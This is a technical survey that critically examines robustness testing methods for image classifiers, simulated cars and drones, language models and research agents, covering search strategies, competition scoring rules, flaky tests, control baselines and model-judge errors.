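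Arif and colleagues checked the predictions on five datasets by running all 216 settings. More than 90 percent of the predicted scores were within 0.1 of the true ones, and on CIFAR-10 and a set of question pairs all of them were within 0.05. These figures slightly overstate the forest's accuracy, because the 216 settings include the 91 it was trained on. If every error larger than 0.1 fell among the other 125 settings, up to 17 percent of the predictions for those settings could be that far off.

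The hardest test used the 27 settings in which all three perturbation levels were 3 or higher, none of which were in the forest's training data. The forest's estimate of their average score was off by up to 0.109, more than the paper's headline figure of 7 percent for overall robustness. A forest predicts by averaging scores from its training data, so it cannot predict a score below the lowest one there. If three strong perturbations together do more damage than any pair, the forest will overestimate the model's robustness. Arif and colleagues recommend that testers who suspect this run some of the three-perturbation settings.

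Skipping the 125 settings saves 58 percent of the model runs. TestifAI saves more by testing images in batches of 100 and stopping when its latest estimates differ by less than 0.005. The total savings were 61.6 percent on CIFAR-10, 72.7 percent on handwritten digits, about 73 percent on driving scenes and 83 percent on traffic signs. Early stopping saved no additional runs on the question pairs, where running all the settings took about 47 hours.

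At the same total budget, running the simplest settings first gave more accurate predictions than choosing settings at random, both with three perturbations and with four.

### Severe damage to recognisable inputs

The perturbation setting that reduces accuracy the most is often the one that ruins the images, and a failure on a ruined image reveals little about the model. Testers cannot reliably exclude such settings by adding up their perturbation levels. Arif and colleagues show two versions of a driving scene whose levels both add up to 10, but one is still usable and the other probably is not.

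*TESTNAV*, by the same researchers, therefore scores each setting on two quantities:

accuracy lost = accuracy on the original inputs − accuracy on the changed inputs

input fidelity = similarity between the changed inputs and the originals

It treats a negative loss as 0 and scales both scores from 0 to 1. For programming tasks, it replaces accuracy with a score for how reliably the model's code passes the tests.

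Four perturbations at six levels each give 6⁴ = 1,296 settings. The researchers ran all of them on each of four benchmarks: 10,000 small photographs, 1,000 pairs of questions that may or may not mean the same thing, and the programming task sets HumanEval and MBPP. This gave them the true Pareto front, the settings that no other setting dominates, so they could check how quickly different searches found it.

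The front depends on how the tester measures fidelity. For photographs, the researchers used two measures. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of each changed image with its original. KID uses another network to extract features from both sets of images and compares the sets as a whole. Suppose three settings score as follows, with higher fidelity meaning closer to the originals:

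| Setting | Accuracy lost | Fidelity by SSIM | Fidelity by KID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, level 3 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Blur, level 3 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Brightness, level 4 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The choice of image metric can change which perturbations are on the Pareto front, even when the model's errors are the same. With SSIM, blur beats brightness on both scores, so noise and blur are on the front. Switching to KID puts noise and brightness on the front instead, because noise now beats blur on both scores.

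The real fronts for photographs had 27 settings under either measure, but different kinds of settings:

| Fidelity measure | One perturbation | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 9 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| KID | 4 | 7 | 14 | 2 |

A tester who applied one perturbation at a time, as in ImageNet-C, would find a third of the front when using SSIM and about a seventh when using KID. Neither measure can confirm that an image is valid. Arif and colleagues found images with the same KID score where one was recognisable and the other was not.

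### When simpler searches did better

TESTNAV searches the settings with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that ranks candidates on several objectives. The researchers compared it with two simpler searches that use a single score, the smaller of accuracy lost and fidelity. One is a greedy search, which starts from a random setting, changes one level by one step whenever this improves the score, and restarts from another setting when no such change helps. The other is an ordinary genetic algorithm.

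The table shows how early each search found the front. A search that tries settings in random order finds the front at a steady rate and scores about 0.5. A search that finds it almost immediately would score close to 1. The two text measures are chrF, which compares sequences of characters, and BERT-F1, which uses a language model to compare meaning.

| Benchmark and fidelity measure | TESTNAV | Greedy | Genetic | Random |
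|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, SSIM | 0.704 | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Photographs, KID | 0.686 | 0.464 | 0.552 | 0.503 |
| Question pairs, chrF | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.693 | 0.526 |
| Question pairs, BERT-F1 | 0.651 | 0.782 | 0.707 | 0.514 |
| HumanEval, chrF | 0.729 | 0.742 | 0.753 | 0.502 |
| HumanEval, BERT-F1 | 0.730 | 0.783 | 0.767 | 0.522 |
| MBPP, chrF | 0.697 | 0.681 | 0.640 | 0.514 |
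| MBPP, BERT-F1 | 0.690 | 0.751 | 0.631 | 0.490 |

TESTNAV was clearly the best on photographs, but a simpler search was best in five of the six comparisons on text and code. Greedy search was best in all three that used BERT-F1. The comparison even favoured TESTNAV somewhat, because the researchers chose its settings by testing 64 combinations on these same benchmarks, then ran the genetic algorithm with the settings that suited TESTNAV.

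The researchers attribute the results to the shape of the front, saying that TESTNAV helps when the front is broad. That is plausible, because the simpler searches look for a balance between the two scores and may miss the ends of the front. But the number of settings on the front cannot be the whole explanation, because greedy search won on the largest front, which had 30 settings and came from a code benchmark with BERT-F1.

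TESTNAV had to run between 35.8 and 89.3 percent of the 1,296 settings (roughly 460 to 1,160) to find the complete front. At the upper end, it saves few runs compared with testing every setting. Testers also cannot tell when the front is complete unless they have run every setting.

Searching only for the greatest loss of accuracy scored between 0.185 and 0.384, which is worse than random order. This kind of search favors the most heavily damaged inputs, and little of the front lies among them. Searching only for high fidelity scored between 0.612 and 0.771, even though it ignored the model's errors. Its best score is higher than any of TESTNAV's, so it must have beaten TESTNAV in at least one comparison. The researchers conclude that a search needs both objectives, but their results support the need for fidelity much better than the need for accuracy loss.

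They also tried to find the front for photographs with seven signals from earlier work, including neuron coverage, the model's uncertainty, and surprise adequacy, the measure behind surprise coverage. With SSIM, TESTNAV eventually found 99.3 percent of the front. The best of the seven signals, k-multisection coverage, found 90.0 percent, and top-k coverage found 49.6 percent. With KID, k-multisection coverage matched TESTNAV at 99.3 percent.

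That match is weak evidence that k-multisection coverage points towards severe failures. The budget allowed 6,480 attempts, five times the number of settings, so a search could find most of the front just by trying new settings. Trying all 1,296 settings once each in random order would find the whole front.

### Consequences for cars and drones

A one-percentage-point drop in accuracy can mean harmless misclassifications or a crash. For a simulated vehicle, a tester can measure the physical result directly. The simplest measure for a car is how far it strays from its lane, which DeepJanus used as its fitness function. But severity also depends on traffic, since crossing the line by half a metre is harmless on an empty road and can be fatal in front of a lorry.

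Time to collision takes other vehicles into account:

time to collision = distance to the obstacle ÷ speed at which the gap is closing

Distance and time to collision can rank the danger of two situations differently. A car 20 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second has 2 seconds before it hits, while a car 5 metres behind and closing at 1 metre per second has 5 seconds. The first car is in more danger when measured by time, even though it is farther away. Neither measure includes how bad the crash would be, which depends on the speed of impact and what the car hits.

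An annual competition for drone testing tools scores failures by distance. The tools place box-shaped obstacles around the planned route of a simulated drone, which flies with the open-source autopilot PX4. Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues (2024), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, give each flight points for the drone's closest approach to an obstacle:

| Closest approach | Points |
|---|---|
| Under 0.25 m | 5 |
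| 0.25 m to under 1 m | 2 |
| 1 m to under 1.5 m | 1 |
| 1.5 m or more | 0 |

The organisers fly each test several times and average the points. They then calculate:

test score = 10 × average points ÷ (number of obstacles² × average flight time in minutes)

Suppose one test has two obstacles, and the drone comes within 0.2, 0.8 and 1.6 metres of them in three flights. That earns 5, 2 and 0 points, an average of 2.33. With a flight time of two minutes, the score is 23.3 ÷ (4 × 2) = 2.9. In another two-minute test, the drone hits one of four obstacles on every flight. It averages 5 points but scores only 50 ÷ (16 × 2) = 1.6. Because the score also rewards simple tests and short flights, a test that causes a crash every time can rank below one that causes a crash only occasionally. Rewarding simple tests is reasonable, since a drone that cannot avoid two boxes has a more basic problem than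 one that cannot avoid four, but it means the score does not measure severity alone.

According to the call for the 2026 competition at ICST, a software testing conference, tests should cause crashes or significant deviations from the flight path. But tests earn points only for bringing the drone close to obstacles, so a test that sends it far off course in open space earns nothing.

The organisers have changed the rest of the scoring twice, as Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, describe:

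| Year | Tests the organisers fly | What the ranking combines |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20 at random from each tool's list | Test scores, with a penalty for similar flights and half credit for tests not flown |
| 2025 | 20 that the tool selects | Rank for failures (75%) and for diversity (25%) |
| 2026 | 20 that the tool selects | Rank for failures (50%), for diversity of obstacles (25%) and for diversity of flight paths (25%) |

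The half credit in 2024 rewarded long lists of tests. If every test flown scored 1 and there was no penalty, a tool with 20 tests earned 20 points and a tool with 100 equally good tests earned 20 + 80 × 0.5 = 60. The later rules removed this advantage, but they use ranks, which discard the size of the differences between scores. The top two failure scores were 9.30 and 9.14 on one 2025 mission and 10.89 and 2.93 on another, but both leads counted as one rank.

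Counting failures and scoring them gave different winners. These are results for three of the tools on the mission with the narrow lead:

| Tool | Tests reported | Confirmed within 1.5 m, out of 20 flown | Failure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Random | 66 | 12 | 9.30 |
| Shrinah and colleagues' tool | 59 | 19 | 9.14 |
| PALM | 82 | 20 | 3.58 |

PALM reported the most tests, and all 20 that were flown were confirmed, but it scored less than half as high as either rival. Its tests must have had more distant approaches, more obstacles or longer flights.

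Shrinah and colleagues trained a small network to predict how close the drone would come to the obstacles, and simulated only the most promising layouts. About 42 percent of these brought the drone within 1.5 metres, compared with about 10 percent of the layouts in the training data. The comparison is rough because the training data came from a different, simpler mission. On the competition missions, the network's predictions were typically off by 0.7 to 1.5 metres, which is large relative to the 1.5-metre threshold, so simulation was still needed to determine whether a layout met it.

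The 2026 competition for self-driving cars did not score severity at all. Aryan, Fulcini and colleagues (2026), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*, asked tools to put existing simulation tests in an order that reveals failures early. Their main score depends only on the positions of the failing tests:

score = 1 − (sum of the positions of failing tests ÷ (number of tests × number of failing tests)) + 1 ÷ (2 × number of tests)

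If the first and fourth of ten tests fail, the score is 1 − 5 ÷ 20 + 1 ÷ 20 = 0.80. The score would be the same if the first test revealed a minor failure and the fourth a high-speed crash.

The only tool entered, ITEP4SDC, averaged 0.79, compared with 0.50 for random order. But it failed to produce an order for 35,659 of the 41,600 test suites, and its average is based on only the other 14 percent. Random order worked on every suite, so the two averages may cover different sets of tests.

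### Failures that vanish on a rerun

An image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same image, but a simulated drone can crash on one flight and pass safely on the next. Software engineers call such tests flaky. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* asked tools to report failing tests, yet many did not fail again. On one mission the tool CAMBA reported 33 tests, and none of the 20 that the organisers selected earned any points. Some may have broken the rules on placing obstacles, but chance probably explains part of the result.

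Fixed random seeds are supposed to make simulator runs repeatable. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several reasons why they do not always succeed, including physics calculations, image rendering and processes that run at the same time. The tested system can also cause variation. For example, one lift controller in the paper uses a randomised search to assign lifts, so its behaviour varies even in a perfectly repeatable simulator.

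Estimates of the share of tests that are flaky vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1 to 5 percent of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failing test. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) describes a study of the driving simulator CARLA in which a third of the scenarios were potentially flaky. The definition matters because tiny variations can push a car over the limit if it is already driving close to it, but not if it is in the middle of its lane.

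A search for failures makes the problem worse because it selects the runs that went badly. Suppose a generator simulates 1,050 tests once each. The drone has a 5 percent chance of coming too close to an obstacle in 1,000 of them and a 90 percent chance in the other 50. The generator would report about 50 failures from the first group and 45 from the second. If the tester ran these 95 tests again, only about 43 would fail (50 × 0.05 + 45 × 0.9), so more than half of the reported failures would not recur.

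Shrinah and colleagues measured how many reported failures were confirmed when they flew each test three more times and averaged the closest approach. Under the 2024 rules, 53 of 60 tests from their tool were confirmed (88.3 percent), compared with 30 of 60 for WOGAN-UAV, the winner of that year's competition, on the same missions. Under the 2025 rules, 58 of 60 tests from their tool were confirmed (96.7 percent). Tests were picked at random under the 2024 rules, but the tool could submit its highest-scoring ones under the 2025 rules, so the increase does not necessarily mean that it produced more reliable tests.

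Averaging distances can also hide a dangerous failure. If a drone hits an obstacle on one flight and stays 2.5 and 2.6 metres away on the other two, the average is 1.7 metres, so the test does not count as confirmed. The competition's points system scores each flight before averaging, so the same test earns (5 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 1.67 points. Scoring each flight first is better for judging severity, because a crash is still serious when the other two flights are safe.

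A failure that disappears when the test is rerun can still matter, depending on its cause. *SensoDat* (2024), which presents the dataset used in the self-driving competition, warns that flaky tests do not necessarily reveal bugs in the tested system. The drone's developers have nothing to fix if the simulator caused the crash, but if the drone's own software behaves differently from flight to flight, an occasional crash in simulation may predict occasional crashes in reality.

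More runs would show how often a test fails, but the competition repeats each test too few times to find rare failures. A drone that crashes on one flight in ten will complete three flights without crashing 73 percent of the time (0.9³). A tester would need 29 flights for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one crash.

A second simulator can help identify failures that the first one caused. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes an earlier method called digital siblings, which tests a car separately in two simulators and combines the results. Failures that occur in both should be less flaky, and the combined results predicted failures in a more faithful simulation of the car better than either simulator's results alone. However, requiring a failure to occur in both could discard a real failure that only one simulator is accurate enough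 to reproduce.

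## Robustness tests for language models and agents

Language models take text instead of pixels, so a tester cannot brighten an input by 5 percent. The smallest possible edit adds, removes or replaces a whole character, and one character can change the right answer. Take the question "What was the capital of Brazil in 1950?", to which the answer is Rio de Janeiro:

| Change | New question | Right answer |
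|---|---|---|
| Misspell a word | What was the captial of Brazil in 1950? | Rio de Janeiro |
| Paraphrase | Which city was Brazil's capital in 1950? | Rio de Janeiro |
| Mistype a digit | What was the capital of Brazil in 1970? | Brasília |
| Leave out the year | What was the capital of Brazil? | Unclear |

The mistyped digit changes fewer characters than the misspelling, but it changes the correct answer to "Brasília". The number of changed characters is therefore a poor guide to whether an edit preserves the label.

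If a tester reorders the options of a multiple-choice question, the correct letter may change, and the answer key must then be updated. In a coding task, renaming a variable everywhere leaves the program's behaviour the same, but missing one occurrence can break it. For an agent that searches the web, a tester can also reword a search query partway through the task.

Each kind of edit can be made in many ways, so some studies score a model by its worst result over several versions. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) does this for code. The measured damage to the performance of CodeGen-16B, an older model, grew as the number of versions rose from one to ten, especially for edits to syntax and function descriptions. The paper recommends five versions to balance the strength of the test against the work of running it. Scores based on different numbers of versions are not comparable because each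 added version is another chance for the model to fail, which is also why a seed failure rate rises with the number of variants.

### How much small edits matter

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applies four groups of edits to widely used tests: word-level edits, such as typos and extra spaces; padding around the question, such as quotation marks or blank lines; added context, such as emotional phrases and personas; and paraphrases. For each group, the table shows the largest drop in accuracy from any edit, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

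| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Edits that changed the correct answer explain little of this damage. The researchers had a model check samples of every kind of edit, and three experts checked some of the riskiest ones. In 99.8 percent of the judged cases, the edited question kept all the crucial information. But the table reports the worst edit in each group, which somewhat exaggerates the damage when results also vary by chance.

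*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) concludes that different kinds of edits are largely interchangeable sources of noise. This conclusion does not fit the Llama 3.1 8B results, where padding was very harmful but paraphrasing was harmless. It fits Claude Opus 4.5 better, though typos and spacing still stand out.

Romanou and colleagues also calculated a brittleness score, the share of the variance in a model's correctness that comes from differences among versions of the same question. Suppose a test has two questions with four versions each, and a model correctly answers all four versions of the first and two of the second. Its accuracy is 0.75, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The accuracies for the two questions, 1 and 0.5, have a variance of 0.0625. The other 0.125 comes from differences among versions, so the brittleness score is 0.125 ÷ 0.1875,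 or about 67 percent.

A model unaffected by wording could have the same score if it randomly got the second question right half the time. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they treat the score as an upper limit on the effect of wording. The score was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones.

### Failures without a perturbation

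Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Agents vary even more because their search results can change between runs. If a system answers a question correctly 90 percent of the time, it will pass three screening runs on that question with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. It then has a 10 percent chance of failing the next run, even if the tester changes nothing.

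Suppose a system always answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and has a 90 percent chance of answering each of the other 400 correctly. About 892 questions pass all three screening runs and become seeds, including 292 of the less reliable 400. A generator that returned every seed unchanged would find about 29 failures. If it returned each seed 20 times, about 256 seeds would fail at least once, giving a seed failure rate of 29 percent even though no question was perturbed.

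A fair count therefore needs a control in which the tester runs the unchanged seeds again:

excess failure rate = share of perturbed runs that fail − share of new unperturbed runs that fail

If 72 of 400 perturbed runs fail (18 percent) and 28 of 400 unperturbed runs fail (7 percent), the difference is 11 percentage points, so only about 44 of the 72 failures are attributable to the perturbations. The screening runs cannot serve as the control, because every seed passed them by definition. The control must also use each seed as often as the generator did, or unreliable seeds could have more weight in one group than in the other. If the tester changes a search query in the middle of a task, the control should resume from the same point with the original query.

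This control corrects the total but does not identify which failures are real. To identify them, the tester has to run both versions of a question several times. If the original fails once in ten runs and the perturbed version fails eight times, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, whereas one failure in a single run is much weaker evidence.

A different control is needed to show that a particular kind of edit matters. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 percent of them. As a control, they paraphrased one sentence instead, which changed 14.1 percent of the answers. The difference was not statistically significant, so the gender-swap result alone is not evidence of gender bias.

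They also re-examined a published study of medical advice, using paraphrases that changed about the same share of the text as the edits under test. This match matters because longer paraphrases changed more answers. The edits had a significant effect beyond that of paraphrasing in only 5 of 120 tests. In a separate check against repeated runs of unchanged prompts, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model showed an effect, but 12 of those effects disappeared when the edits were compared with paraphrases.

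That study included only 100 patients, so it may have missed some real effects. The paraphrase control tests whether the model responds to gender in particular or to almost any rewording. It should not replace the unperturbed control, because a paraphrase that changes an answer is still a robustness failure.

### When another model judges the answers

An image classifier returns a label, which a program can compare with the correct one. A language model may answer "Rio", "Rio de Janeiro" or "It was Rio, until 1960", and a program that looks for an exact match would reject two of these. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that fixed scoring rules like this have made models look more sensitive to prompts than they are. It tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. For the four open models, the correlation between model rankings under different templates was 0.31 when fixed rules scored the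 answers and 0.92 when a language model scored them.

Model judges make their own mistakes, though, and these matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a judge catches 90 percent of the wrong answers but also rejects 5 percent of the right ones. It reports 90 real failures and 45 false ones, so a third of the reported failures are false. If people label a sample of the answers, the tester can estimate both error rates and correct the total:

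real failure rate = (reported failure rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of wrong answers caught − false alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.135 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10, which is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction for both error rates, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the labelled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge has the same error rates for every model it scores. A judge may also make more mistakes on answers to perturbed questions than to the originals, so the labelled sample should include both.

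The wording of a judge's instructions can also change which response it prefers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges the same ten questions with two equivalent sets of instructions and ran each 20 times. GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the same response under both sets on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, and these are small, older models. Still, the results suggest that a robustness test should keep its judging instructions fixed.

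### False alarms in metamorphic tests

Testers who lack correct answers can also use metamorphic relations to test language models. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 relations from earlier papers and implements 36 of them. Most require the answer to stay the same after a change to the input, such as a typo or a paraphrase. Others require the answer to change, for example after the tester adds a negation.

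They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, none of which is a current model. On average, 18 percent of the tests violated their relation, with rates from 0 to 80 percent for individual relations. The tasks came from labelled datasets, so the researchers could also check whether the answer to the original input was right:

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
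|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The tests missed 27 of the 37 wrong original answers, usually because the model was wrong in the same way both times. But in 11 percent of cases, they flagged a problem that checking the original answer would not have revealed.

Three of the researchers then examined more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62 percent to be real failures. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the same testing tool, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0 to 70 percent depending on the relation and task. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed too much or too little. One "misspelling" turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a person might not recognise. Others came from comparing the outputs. For example, the program treated "son" and "successor" as conflicting descriptions of how Charles II was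 related to Charles I, although both are correct.

Cho and colleagues also reran all 99,099 violations nine more times and concluded that random variation was not a major concern. Sixty-two percent failed in at least six of the ten runs, and 28 percent failed in all ten. This is reassuring about many of the violations, but the other 38 percent failed in half the runs or fewer. They did not measure how often a model's answer changes when the input stays the same. If a model gives one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, two runs will produce different answers in 18 percent of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

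Repeating a test also does not remove every false alarm, because a reliable model will be marked wrong every time if an edit has changed the right answer. In the hand-checked sample, 46 percent of the false alarms caused by bad edits recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21 percent of the real failures.

Developers can respond to a real violation by adjusting the prompt or filtering the output, but *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that the root cause may be in the model.

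### Testing research agents with EMBERS

Deep research systems take many steps to answer a question, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. *EMBERS* starts with 1,932 trajectories, which are records of a system's reasoning, searches and answer, from DeepDiver, WebSailor and WebExplorer. In 384 trajectories with wrong answers, it looks for the earliest mistake that the system never corrected. It sorts these mistakes into nine categories and turns eight of the categories into rules for making new tests.

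| Defect | Share of failures | How EMBERS tests for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Breaking down the question** | **65.6%** | |
| Misreads ambiguous wording | 18.8% | Makes times or references easier to misread |
| Cannot identify an obscure description | 10.9% | Replaces a name with an indirect description |
| Drops necessary context | 18.5% | Makes qualifiers less explicit |
| Overlooks important clues | 17.4% | Adds true but irrelevant background |
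| **Searching the web** | **24.2%** | |
| Follows a popular related topic | 4.7% | Adds such a topic to the search |
| Is sensitive to search wording | 5.7% | Adds unrelated words or uses colloquial language |
| Mistranslates a name or phrase | 2.6% | Uses other translations or mixes languages |
| Cannot read a web page | 11.2% | No test, because the cause is outside the system |
| **Final reasoning** | **10.2%** | |
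| Fails at a simple operation after long research | 10.2% | Adds a counting, sorting or arithmetic step |

In one case of dropped context, a system needed to find out when a film was set. It shortened "story setting time" to "story time" in its search, which could lead to the release date instead.

EMBERS uses these rules in a fuzzing loop:

1. Run each candidate question three times and keep it as a seed only if the system answers correctly every time.
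2. Choose a seed, giving preference to those with fewer earlier mutations and fewer previous selections.
3. Decide with equal probability whether to change the user's question or an intermediate search, then pick a suitable rule at random.
4. Have a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, make the change and check its facts on the web.
5. Run the system from the beginning if the question has changed, or resume from the changed search.
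6. Have DeepSeek-V3.2 compare the new answer with the reference answer, and record a failure if it is wrong.
7. If the answer is right, keep the input for further mutation only if its trajectory is longer than any earlier one from the same original question and rule.

The last step relies on a pattern in the first study, where trajectories with wrong answers averaged 19.86 steps and those with right answers averaged 15.19. Longer trajectories also have more places to make a change. But they may come from harder questions, so length is only a rough guide to where failures are.

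One experiment compared EMBERS with two other test generators: RobustAlpacaEval, which paraphrases questions, and DR-Arena, which builds new research tasks from live web pages. They were run on two systems, WebSailor and WebExplorer, each with two language models and four sets of questions. In each of these 16 settings, the generators had 24 hours. EMBERS found 8,340 failures in total, 3.21 times as many as DR-Arena and 7.87 times as many as RobustAlpacaEval, and it found the most in 15 settings.

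EMBERS found 3.21 times as many failures as DR-Arena, mostly because it was faster. It ran 3.11 times as many tests, so its input failure rate was only about 3 percent higher (3.21 ÷ 3.11 = 1.03). Compared with RobustAlpacaEval, it ran 4.45 times as many tests and had an input failure rate about 1.8 times as high. Speed is an advantage when each test takes minutes, but it does not show that EMBERS's defect-based rules make better individual tests than DR-Arena's.

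The stronger evidence against DR-Arena comes from two people who assessed 384 inputs from each generator without knowing which generator made which.

| Generator | Kept the original request | Kept the necessary information | Judge's verdict was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBERS | 93.49% | 88.80% | 88.02% |
| DR-Arena | 28.13% | 65.89% | 58.59% |
| RobustAlpacaEval | 99.22% | 99.22% | 89.32% |

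Most of DR-Arena's inputs changed the original task, so it makes little sense to compare the answers to them with the original reference answer. Correcting for this would widen EMBERS's lead over DR-Arena but could narrow its lead over RobustAlpacaEval, whose inputs were almost all valid.

About 43 of the 384 EMBERS inputs had lost necessary information. If these were mostly among the reported failures, the share of spurious failures would be well above 11 percent. This is plausible because the rule that makes context less explicit had the highest failure rate, at 66 percent, and the most common problem with invalid inputs was the loss of a clue that identified the answer. In one question about the Eurovision Song Contest, this rule replaced the year and the scores with vague descriptions, so the countries could no longer be identified. Fidelity scores for each rule would show how much of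 its failure rate came from invalid questions.

EMBERS also lacks an unperturbed control. Its seeds must pass three runs, but each generated test runs only once, and the researchers acknowledge that randomness may affect the counts. This could be a serious problem for hard questions. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, WebSailor passed all three runs on only 90 of 1,266 questions. If it had the same 41 percent chance of answering every question correctly, about 90 questions would pass all three runs by chance (1,266 × 0.414³), and 59 percent of those would fail an unchanged rerun. EMBERS's failure rate on BrowseComp was 41 percent, or 502 of 1,233 inputs. Questions surely differ in difficulty, so the seeds must be more reliable than this extreme case implies, but measuring how much more would require rerunning them unchanged.

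For the same reason, it means little that 89 of those 90 seeds produced at least one failure. Each seed had about 14 tests on average, and a model with a 90 percent chance of answering a question correctly would fail at least once in 14 runs about three quarters of the time, even if the question never changed.

Researchers switched off parts of EMBERS to see which ones helped it find failures. Without web searches during mutation, it found 28 percent fewer failures, but it also ran 33 percent fewer tests. It found 20 percent fewer when it chose rules without first choosing between questions and searches. Removing the rules for keeping and selecting seeds reduced the number of failures found by less than 5 percent, which could be due to chance.

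The tests may still be useful for training. The researchers fine-tuned WebSailor's 32-billion-parameter model on trajectories that EMBERS had produced from a separate set of questions. The share of questions it answered correctly in all three runs rose from 48.54 to 54.49 percent on FRAMES, a set of questions that combine several sources, and from 60.43 to 69.57 percent on FRAMES-ZH, a Chinese version with 230 questions. Requiring three correct runs makes these gains more convincing than gains in single-run accuracy. But the researchers did not compare the model with one trained on trajectories from unchanged questions, so the gains may come from extra practice at research rather than from the perturbations. They also did not test whether the new model withstands perturbations better.

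### Consistency on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) includes repeated runs in its score. Its 544 questions are meant to be easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three close variants. A variant may have a different correct answer from its seed, unlike a label-preserving perturbation, but solving it should take the same skill.

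They ran every question six times on 18 models. The strictest score estimates the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. For one question with c correct answers out of six, the chance that four randomly chosen runs are all correct is:

consistency = number of ways to choose 4 of the c correct runs ÷ number of ways to choose 4 of all 6 runs

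A question answered correctly in five of six tries scores 5 ÷ 15 = 33 percent. The family score is the product of the scores for its four questions. If a model makes no mistakes on three questions and one mistake in six tries on the fourth, its single-try accuracy for the family is 96 percent, but its family score is 33 percent.

| Model | Single try | Same question, 4 of 4 tries | Whole family, 16 of 16 tries |
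|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try but averaged only 86 percent on whole families. Some drop is inevitable because all 16 answers in a family have to be right. If each answer independently had a 97 percent chance of being right, the family score would be 61 percent (0.97¹⁶). The real scores are higher because errors cluster on a few questions. Across the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes.

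Four people attempted each seed without tools, and their accuracy on the seeds in the final test was 90.8 percent, below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody measured how consistent people are across repeats and variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86 percent.

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and later kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. When they cut each family from five questions to four, they often dropped the variant that models passed most frequently. The test therefore contains more questions that models get wrong than a random sample of easy questions would, so a score of 86 percent does not mean that models are unreliable on 14 percent of everyday tasks.

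The filter is weaker than it may sound, because one wrong answer in 20 runs was enough to satisfy it. If all five models had only a 2 percent chance of getting a question wrong, there would be at least one error in 20 runs about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). Also, 16 of the 18 models in the results came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so they did not use those models' mistakes to filter the questions.

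The filter may still have affected the ranking. Of the seven models used in it, three were from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. New models may share weaknesses with earlier ones from the same company. If so, the questions would be somewhat harder for Google's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models took the top two places. A set of easy questions chosen without first testing any model on them would show whether that lead depends on the selection.

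## How test results relate to adversarial attacks

Like a test generator, an adversarial attack changes an input until the model fails, and some programs serve as both. For example, Xiao and colleagues developed AdvGAN as an attack, and Mzoughi and colleagues compared it with test generators. The two differ mainly in what people conclude from the results. Attack researchers want to know whether any permitted change could make the model fail. Testers often also want to know how many kinds of failure there are and how often they would occur in use.

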